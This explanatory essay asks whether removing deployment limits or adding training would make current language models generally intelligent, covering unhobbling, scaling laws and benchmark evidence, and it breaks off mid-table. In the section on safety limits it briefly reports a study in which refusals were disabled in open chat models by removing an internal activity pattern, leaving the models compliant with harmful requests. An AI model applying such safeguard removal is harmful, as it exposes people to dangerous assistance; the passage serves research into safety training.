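# Whether removing limits or adding training would turn today's AI into general intelligence

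## Limits on running a model and limits in the model itself

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) informally means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a person can, though researchers also use stricter, conflicting definitions. The systems closest to it today run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data to produce text. Researchers disagree about what these systems still lack. Some hold that the models already have most of what they need, but that people run them with no memory between sessions, little time to work on each problem, and few tools. Others think the models need more training. Still others think the models are missing an essential mechanism that neither better running conditions nor more of the same training would supply.

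The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this disagreement among experts it interviewed about the obstacles to AGI. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* reports that some experts expect continued scaling of language models to be enough, while others expect AGI to need a fundamentally different approach. AISI mostly chose interviewees who held the first view, so its findings don't show how common each view is among experts.

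### One request, from start to finish

A model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. Developers set these weights by training the model. In pretraining, the broadest stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more likely. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then normally freezes the weights and releases the model. Running the model after that is called inference.

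Suppose an accountant asks an AI system why a company's ledger doesn't match its bank statement. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, first combines the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the accountant's message into one text. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model uses the list of tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The harness adds that token to the end of the list, and the model repeats the computation to get the next one.

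The accountant may never see much of what the model writes. Before answering, the model usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. If it writes down a subtotal, it can use that subtotal in every later step. The length of this reasoning is limited by the inference budget, a cap on computation that developers usually count in tokens. The model may also write a command to open the ledger. The harness recognises the command, runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

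All of this has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. If the ledger is too long, the harness must leave some of it out or replace earlier material with a summary (compaction). When the accountant ends the session, the contents of the window are gone (a session reset), and the weights are the same as before the request. Next month the system will process the same ledger as if for the first time, unless the harness saved some notes and puts them back into the window.

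Much of what an AI system does depends on things other than its weights. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores. They treat everything else (tokenizer, sampling procedure, hidden instructions, content filters, tools) as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is taking an eye test. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, but it is useful here because the dispute about AGI is over whether today's limits lie in the model or in the conditions under which it runs.

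### Three claims that people run together

A limit on running a model is a background condition that lowers its performance and can be removed without changing the weights. An ability is missing from the model itself if the model can't show it under any conditions except those that do the work for it. Some limits belong partly to each category. For example, a harness may use only part of a context window, which is easy to change, but the window's maximum length usually depends on training.

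With that in place, the optimistic case comes apart into claims of very different strength.

*The same weights would do more under better conditions.* To show this, an experimenter tests one model twice, changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. Comparing this year's product with last year's doesn't isolate one change, because the weights and the harness have usually both changed. The experimenter also has to check that the new condition didn't reveal the answer. The modest form of the claim, that some changes in conditions help, is hardly in doubt. Harding and Sharadin list gains from worked examples in the prompt, chain of thought, different sampling, and, on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples), a different way of splitting text into tokens. How large such gains can get, and on which tasks, remains open.

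*A little further training would release much more.* Further training changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin think light retraining differs from training proper only in degree. But if a model starts to succeed after retraining that took a tiny fraction of its original computation, they accept this as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. Anyone making this claim would therefore need to report that fraction and give some reason to think the retraining did not simply teach the skill, such as occasional successes by the original model. This evidence would not show whether a great deal more training would produce AGI.

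*Lifting limits would be enough for AGI.* This is a much bigger claim, and it does not follow from the other two. A longer chain of thought might greatly improve a model's performance on puzzles and still leave it unable to learn an unfamiliar job. Testing the claim would require lifting the limits together and trying the model on the whole range of tasks that AGI is supposed to cover. The remaining failures would be the most informative results, and a single persistent failure on a central task would count for more than many gains elsewhere.

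AISI expects that models could get better at learning on the job through larger or better-used context windows, which might leave the weights unchanged, or through quick methods of adapting the weights to a particular use. Some of the experts it interviewed thought AGI impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. If they are right, improving how a model is run without changing its weights will not produce AGI, unless saved text can do the same job as changed weights.

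### Competence and performance

The idea that a system can have an ability and fail to show it is much older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, the knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language on actual occasions, where memory limits, distractions and slips interfere. He took the subject of linguistics to be an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by these factors.

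*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb, and someone who gets lost in a sentence with three nested clauses still knows how clauses nest. But someone who speaks only English and fails to follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Behaviour alone does not show whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from trouble using it.

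Psychologists test whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or some other obstacle by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, a test that needs no hands. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. The same method can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the failure persisted when speech wasn't required, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

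For machines, he proposes three ways to make a comparison fair: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on humans, or fit the task to each. One of his examples is image classifiers that confidently give meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle", which people find bizarre. The classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

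Other differences between people and machines remained even when the comparison was fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people need six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone considers possible excuses for the networks and finds that none applies, because people and machines had the same two labels and the images were simple and not tailored to human vision. He rightly limits his conclusion to that kind of network, since a deficit in one design is weak evidence of a deficit in another.

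One of Firestone's cases is less clear than he suggests. Many image classifiers rely on texture, so they label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues built a training set in which texture gave no clue to the right label, and networks trained on it relied on shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could have used shape all along but nothing in their environment had required it. But the new training changed the weights. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the result shows what a network design can learn and leaves open whether the earlier networks could have used shape.

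Some obstacles to a language model's performance come from the test, and others come from the system being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two mistakes that come from judging models by human standards. One is overlooking side factors that hinder a competent model, and the other is dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because it differs from the human way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, discusses the side factors they list: test demands unrelated to the ability being tested, too little computation, and interference between processes inside the model. It concludes that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability.

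Test demands can mask a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model fresh from pretraining may be unable to answer a question about another person's false belief in the format the test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. The paper also warns that comparisons with people are often lopsided, because the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

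Chomsky could set memory limits aside because, for his purposes, they are irrelevant to grammar. This reasoning is harder to apply to AGI because some other abilities depend on memory. Someone who forgot everything each evening could still speak flawless English but could not learn a trade in the ordinary way. Whether resetting a model between sessions hides an ability or means the model lacks it therefore depends on the ability, and a good part of the disagreement about current systems stems from this.

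### How much help is too much

It is too easy to claim that a model could do a task under the right conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning roughly define a model as able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the relevant range of questions. This definition doesn't restrict the conditions. Suppose a model can only copy text, and its harness contains a calculator. When asked for 23 + 34, the harness works out the sum and sends the model the question with an instruction to output 57, which the model does. It will get every other sum right in the same way, so by this definition it can add. If a mathematician replaced the calculator, the model would also count as able to prove theorems. Any system that can copy text would then count as having every ability whose results someone can write down.

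Requiring reliability does not block this, since the copying model is perfectly reliable. It does rule out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any given proof, but nobody would say that it can prove things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability using *P*(*q*), the probability that the model solves task *q* under a limited budget of computation. A task is within the model's capability if *P*(*q*) reaches a threshold *δ*, effectively impossible if *P*(*q*) falls below a tiny bound *ε*, and unstable if *P*(*q*) is in between.

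The definition has to include the budget. A model that solves a problem on average once in a thousand independent attempts has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of solving it at least once in 5,000. If the harness can recognise a correct answer, the whole system looks dependable, even though each attempt still has only a 0.1% chance of success.

To rule out the copying model, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about what the output is aimed at. They count a model as able to do a task if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They call this "trying", without implying any inner life. To test for it, they suggest altering the input and checking that the output changes if the alteration matters to the task and stays the same if it doesn't. If a model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should give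 58, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should still give 57.

The copying model fails the test only if the experimenter changes the sum in the text that reaches the model and leaves the inserted 57 as it is. The output then stays at 57, which shows that the model is copying. If the accountant types a new sum instead, the calculator recomputes and the output changes correctly, so the system as a whole passes.

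Researchers already do something close to this when they suspect a model is using a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues built examples in which simple cues such as shared words pointed to the wrong answer, and BERT's performance dropped. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

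The same condition separates two ways a better setup can help. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples in a prompt partly serve to get a model to attempt the intended task at all, while chain of thought raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. They add that once the software around a model becomes complex enough, it is better to count the model and software together as a new model. If the accountant's system contains a conventional program that matches ledger entries to bank transactions, and the language model merely passes it the files, the combined system can reconcile accounts, but little of that ability comes from the language model's weights.

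Harding and Sharadin's account has weaknesses. The alteration test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and for some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters. Their procedure also discards every output that was not an attempt at the task before it counts successes, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out what abilities a model has. But for the accountant, a system that can reconcile a ledger but does something else half the time fails half the time. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish a model's general abilities from what it can do in a particular deployment, since a model can have an ability in general and still lack it in that deployment.

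## The case that removable limits are what hold current systems back

The best-known version of the optimistic case is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he meant by AGI. He expected progress to come from more computation for training, algorithms that got more out of each unit of computation, and what he called unhobbling, which means fixing obvious ways a model's default set-up keeps it from using abilities it already has.

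He thought that most of the limitations of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, came from hobbling, and that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". But he never claimed that unhobbling would be enough by itself. His forecast also assumed about 100,000 times more effective training computation in the four years after GPT-4.

### The new hire and the missing months

The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, lists five hobbles. Chatbots had no long-term memory. They couldn't use a computer, apart from a few separate tools. They mostly answered without working through the problem first, so asking one for an essay was like asking a person to hand in their first stream of consciousness. They could handle only short exchanges, not a week of independent work ending in a report. And they had almost no information about the person or company using them.

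Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or message history or seen its code. A month later, the same person is quite useful. Aschenbrenner thought a very long context window might make a model more useful in the same way.

He made a parallel argument about working time. Assuming that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week, he converted the length of a model's reasoning into human hours:

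| Tokens of reasoning | Equivalent human working time | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

At this rate, a working week comes to 240,000 tokens. One million tokens covers about four weeks, so the bottom row needs several million. The rate is a rough guess at the speed of inner speech, and people also do a lot of thinking without words. A person who spends months on a problem also runs experiments, asks colleagues and remembers which approaches failed, and writing more tokens does not by itself give a model any of these.

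Aschenbrenner estimated that models in 2024 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens before getting stuck or going wrong. He called their untapped potential for longer reasoning an overhang, meaning ability that exists in a system but goes unused until someone lifts a limit.

### From Hex to office work

Aschenbrenner estimated the value of the bottom row using a result about Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself and a search program looks ahead to improve on the network's first choice of move. Jones then varied the size of the search for networks at different stages of training on a 9×9 board. A network with ten times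 as much training computation played equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search.

A 15-fold increase in inference computation, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), replaces one order of magnitude of training computation. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions adds four orders of magnitude of inference, equivalent to about 3.3 orders of magnitude of training (4 ÷ 1.2). Aschenbrenner rounded this down to three and compared it, very roughly, to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

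Jones rightly introduced the calculation with an "if", because it runs well past the range of his data. He varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude. Even within that range, each network's gains levelled off as the search grew. The game also suits search unusually well, because the program has the exact rules, can work out what any move leads to, and can determine who has won. By contrast, an accountant's system that explores ten explanations for a missing payment may have no way to determine which one is right.

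The training also differed. Jones trained his networks with a search of 64 positions running alongside them, so they had learned to work with a search before he enlarged it, whereas nobody had trained GPT-4 to reason for a million tokens. Jones suggested that the trade between training and computation during play exists because the latter has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position. That is a reason to expect some trade in other fields, but not any particular rate.

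### Putting the gains on one scale

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already tried to measure what removing limits achieves. A gain on factual questions from a tool is hard to compare with a gain on algebra from a better prompt, so they converted such gains into training computation. Suppose an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with computation *C*. Let *C′* be the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement, with both models trained as efficiently as possible. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. If it is 5, the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training computation would have.

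They sorted enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with figures from Davidson and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
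| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding (software that organises a model's work) | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
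| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains that could be estimated in the survey were above 5 times, and the one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of the original training. A summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the range as 5 to 20 times. Aschenbrenner drew on the survey when he wrote that such techniques typically bring gains of 5 to 30 times.

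Davidson and colleagues acknowledge at length that the measure is rough. They ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors had reasons to pick benchmarks that made their results look good. If extra training barely helps on a benchmark, any enhancement that does help will look enormous there. One of their estimates for a maths benchmark was 1,200,000, which they themselves doubted. The large PaLM model behind the chain-of-thought estimate was undertrained for its size, which inflated the result, and figures from newer models were smaller.

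A gain of 5 on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as good overall as one with five times the training. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, while more pretraining tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several enhancements brings less than the product of their separate gains. The ratio is meaningless for tasks that no bare model can do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, and much of the work that AGI is supposed to cover is of this kind.

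### The 2024 list in late 2026

By late 2026 developers had removed three of Aschenbrenner's five hobbles, at least in the main, and parts of the other two.

Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it has become routine for models to produce long chains of thought before they answer. Models can also now use computers, and an experiment from October 2026 measured how much this helps. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave models machine-learning competitions that people had previously entered. In one condition, the model received a description of the task and data and had to write a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error message. In the other condition, the same model worked in a folder containing the data, where it could explore, run code and debug. The model had six hours in both conditions.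 Access to the folder greatly improved the strongest models' results, and this was the largest effect in the study. Because the interface changed while the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that a removable limit had kept the models from using abilities they already had.

The same experiments bear on the complaint about short exchanges. Brilliantov and colleagues let a model work in a single session for 24 hours, briefly prompting it to continue whenever it stopped. Using GLM 5.2, a model whose weights are public, this simple setup earned medals in 62.5% of the competitions. The best of the elaborate harnesses they compared it with reached 47.1% using the same model. Their tests used a command line, which is narrower than what Aschenbrenner had in mind, a worker who joins video calls and uses the same apps as everyone else.

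Memory and knowledge of the workplace have improved less. A context window of a million tokens can hold many company documents, but only until the session resets, and then the model has to read them again. A later section considers whether saved notes can substitute for learning.

In a one-year retrospective on the essay, Delisle (2025) compared its numbers with public data up to June 2025 and found them mostly accurate, though he listed the unhobbling estimates among those that most needed checking by others. Aschenbrenner's deadline, the end of 2027, has not arrived. But when a current system fails at a job, a lack of time to think or of a computer to work on is often no longer a good explanation, so memory, training or something missing from the model must explain more of the failures.

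### Unhobbling is partly training

The weakest step in the argument is in a footnote. In his main text, Aschenbrenner suggests that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors over long stretches. In the footnote, he concedes that long reasoning "will require a new kind of training", because the internet contains very few records of someone's complete reasoning over a month of work. If models have to learn this skill, lifting a cap on tokens would not be enough.

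His list of past successes is mixed in the same way. Chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolding leave the weights alone, while training on human feedback and the later training that improved GPT-4 after its release change them. One of his best examples combines both kinds of improvement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tested versions of GPT-4 that all came from the same pretrained model. The pretrained model succeeded on 5% of METR's tasks, the version OpenAI first released on 20%, and a version with more training, better tools and better scaffolding on nearly 40%. Those figures don't show how much the tools and scaffolding would have done alone.

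Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, tries to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extended thinking. It estimates that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more pretraining computation on maths and science benchmarks (with a range from 1 to 100), for probably less than 20% more actual training. To split the gain, Epoch used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking on the same weights, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. About half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, appeared with extended thinking off, and the rest appeared with it on. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.

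Some of the "training" half may come from longer answers, because even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Still, the token counts allow a rough check on the Hex calculation. Extended thinking raised output by another 10 to 20 times, for a total of 20 to 60. At Jones's exchange rate, that should equal about 12 to 30 times more training, which is roughly in line with Epoch's central estimate of 10. The uncertainty is far too wide to confirm the rate, and the comparison also includes the effect of the new training and covers less than two of the four orders of magnitude that Aschenbrenner wanted.

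Training also seems to affect how much removing a limit helps. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the finished versions of one model family, DeepSeek V4, gained more from access to the folder than the preview versions did. Adding search procedures or teams of agents brought no significant gain on the strongest models. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate harness scored higher on average, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that training a model to act as an agent replaces much of what engineers used to build around it.

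A model's gains inside a harness can also come from whoever built the harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a large gain for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, inside the best harness tested. The small model gained something from a harness it built itself, but the highest scores required harnesses built by stronger models. The techniques most strongly associated with success put the structure of the task into the software. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin's advice from the previous section applies, and the ability belongs to the model and the software together.

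Extra time to work on a problem does almost nothing for a model that lacks the ability to solve it. In the comments on the forum post *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, one participant objected that no amount of inference computation would let GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, solve problems from a hard school mathematics competition. Another replied that GPT-2 had never been trained in chain of thought. The response was that a model of that size might well learn to do it, but would probably need much more training and would end up so unlike GPT-2 that "unhobbled" would be an odd word for it.

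Not all training adds ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and "creation" for training that extends what it can produce. The name of the training method doesn't establish which has happened. A later section covers the experiments on reinforcement learning. For now, the evidence supports a more modest version of Aschenbrenner's claim, that better conditions together with a little more training can release a great deal of ability. This is easier to defend than the claim that the intelligence was already there and only had to be released.

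### What the early critics said

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that unhobbling a model with tools or chain of thought cannot give it general intelligence, because the model would already need general intelligence to use them well. A model with internet access still has to decide when to search and which results to trust, and one that breaks a problem into steps still has to choose the right steps and carry out each one correctly. He added that false statements would accumulate in long projects, because later steps would build on earlier mistakes.

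Aschenbrenner has a decent reply, which is that a model needs only some judgement to benefit from a tool and can then use the tool to correct some of its mistakes. If a program crashes, for example, the model learns that something in it is broken. The competition results fit this reply, since the same models did far better once they could run their code and see what it did. The reply is weaker where there is no quick feedback. An accountant may not learn for months that an entry was wrong, and a model that misreads an entry in the first hour can spend the rest of the day building on the mistake.

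Kannegieter also relied on test results from 2024, including a best score of 43% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where people averaged 84%. Those scores are out of date, and a later section covers a newer version of the test, ARC-AGI-3. His complaint about the style of argument is less dated. Much of the case for unhobbling rested on what "could" or "might" happen, and calling a model "hobbled" can excuse any failure. If a model fails with tools, a proponent can say it needed more time, and then that it needed memory. The only good defence against this is to name the limit in advance, remove it, and accept the result if the model still fails.

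### Limits imposed for safety or cost

Developers impose some limits on purpose, such as by training models to refuse dangerous requests, and early evidence suggested that this kind of training has side effects. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reported that training GPT-3 on human feedback lowered its scores on some reading and translation tests, although mixing in ordinary pretraining greatly reduced the drop. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a 2023 study of an early GPT-4, said in a talk that the model got worse at drawing a unicorn with code once OpenAI began training it for safety.

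The losses seem to have been small overall. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of exams before and after training on human feedback, and its average was nearly the same, 73.7% and then 74.0%. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals in 13 open chat models by removing a single pattern from their internal activity. The models then complied with harmful requests, while their scores on most general tests barely moved. This makes sense if refusal training mostly teaches a model when to decline and leaves its knowledge in place. Removing refusals would then make the model answer more requests without making it much more capable. That matters a lot for misuse, but it would do little for the accountant, whose requests the model wasn't refusing anyway.

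Limits imposed to save money are different, because spending more can let a system succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail. Some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed multiply the running cost by 100 or more. No company will spend that much on every casual question, but a customer with a valuable problem might.

### Forecasting with an overhang

If a model has an overhang, its abilities can jump without a new training run. A better harness or a lower price for inference can let the same model complete tasks it failed a year earlier. Forecasters who count only large training runs will miss these gains, and so will regulators whose rules apply only to such runs, since many of the enhancements in the 2023 survey cost less than a thousandth as much as the original training.

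Test results are better read as lower bounds. METR publishes time horizons, which measure how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats these figures as lower bounds because better scaffolding might raise them. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolding for two of the models it tested and less on the others, so some of the difference between models may reflect unequal tuning effort.

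For dangerous abilities, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers start protective measures before a model reaches the level that worries them. Anthropic's 2023 policy created a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. The right size is hard to work out. Eli and Joel, writing for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast enhancements improve a fixed model and concluded that there was too little data. Companies have also been vague about how they allow for later enhancements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for its account of this.

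An overhang also runs out. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that unhobblings are "likely finite", and a model that already reasons for hours won't repeat the gain that came from extending its reasoning to minutes. So rapid progress after someone removes a limit is poor evidence that the next year will bring as much. The uncertainty is greatest for models whose weights are public or stolen, because anyone with a copy can keep adding enhancements after the developer finishes testing.

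## The case that more training would close the gap

Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on both much more training and better conditions, but some researchers expect nearly all the progress to come from training. They think a model that fails at a job is usually too small or has had too little data or practice, and that using the same general methods on a larger scale would fix that. Researchers call this the scaling hypothesis.

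### Where the hypothesis came from

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, and simpler methods that used growing computing power eventually outperformed those programs. Sutton singled out search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computation. He was giving advice about research strategy and did not claim that predicting text would lead to AGI, which he has since said he doubts.

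The writer Gwern Branwen made that stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. He argued that a network trained to predict text first learns simple regularities such as spelling and grammar. Once it has learned these, it can reduce its remaining errors only by working out what the text is about. If a document ends with the corrected balance of an account, for example, grammar is enough to predict that a number comes next, but the model has to do the sum to predict which number. On this argument, a big enough network with enough varied data will learn to reason because reasoning is the easiest remaining way to improve its predictions.

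The idea gained credibility when researchers measured how models improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that prediction error fell along smooth curves as they increased model size, data and computation. They advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), using the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion, but about four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

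The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement between the two teams to technicalities. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites one analysis that attributes it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, and another that attributes it to the compute used by a model's last layer and some training settings.

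### What ten times more buys

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula, which *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
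- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can always guess the next word.
- A and B are constants that set how much loss comes from having a finite model and finite data.
- α and β set how fast those two losses shrink as N and D grow.

If E is 1.80 and the other two terms are 0.08 each, which is roughly right for a model like Chinchilla, the loss is 1.96. Both exponents are close to 0.35, so using ten times more parameters and ten times more data divides each of the two terms by about 10^0.35, or 2.2. Each term falls to 0.036, and the loss falls to 1.87. The probability the model assigns to the correct token, as a geometric average, rises from about 14% to about 15%.

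That improvement requires 100 times as much computation, because training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations and both N and D increase tenfold. Another 100-fold increase in computation would lower the loss by only 0.04, less than half as much as the first.

The original fit of this formula was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann's paper had also rounded the results enough to bias predictions, and its error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods, so the advice to scale model size and data together still holds.

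### From prediction to ability

Chinchilla's test scores show that better prediction and better performance tend to go together. But the loss, which measures prediction error, is averaged over an enormous amount of text, most of it unrelated to any particular skill. A model could get much better at bank reconciliations with hardly any change in the average, because so little text contains them. The average could also improve because the model learned more about an unrelated subject, such as football.

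A skill with many steps can seem to appear quite suddenly when only the finished work is tested, even if accuracy on each step rises gradually. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it finishes correctly about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes correctly about 61% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists other departures from smooth improvement, including inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task, and grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

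The scaling hypothesis therefore goes well beyond the scaling laws, which describe how well models predict a given kind of text. To conclude that scaling will lead to AGI, one must also assume that the missing abilities help with prediction, that models will learn them at a loss that is practical to reach, and that the data contain enough evidence of them. Aschenbrenner's own footnote about the scarcity of month-long reasoning on the internet is a reason to doubt the last assumption.

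### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a pretraining run that outsiders estimated to be about ten times the size of GPT-4's. Many people found the model disappointing. OpenAI reported that it solved 36.7% of the problems on a 2024 school mathematics contest, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 87.3%.

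Under the formula, ten times the computation, split evenly between size and data, removes only about a third of the reducible loss. There was therefore no reason to expect a transformation from GPT-4.5, and its results seem weaker evidence for the end of scaling than some commentators thought. They did show that pretraining had become an inefficient way to improve mathematical ability, and developers put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

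Progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted results not used in the fit. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch warns that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and heavier spending on inference all arrived within a few months, so the curves can't separate their effects.

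The three measures that showed acceleration draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it, so it might have missed a change. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the extra training had mostly improved the skills developers trained for.

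Developers also went back to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without giving a figure for computation. Its gains over its predecessor were very uneven:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work at a command line) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
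| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

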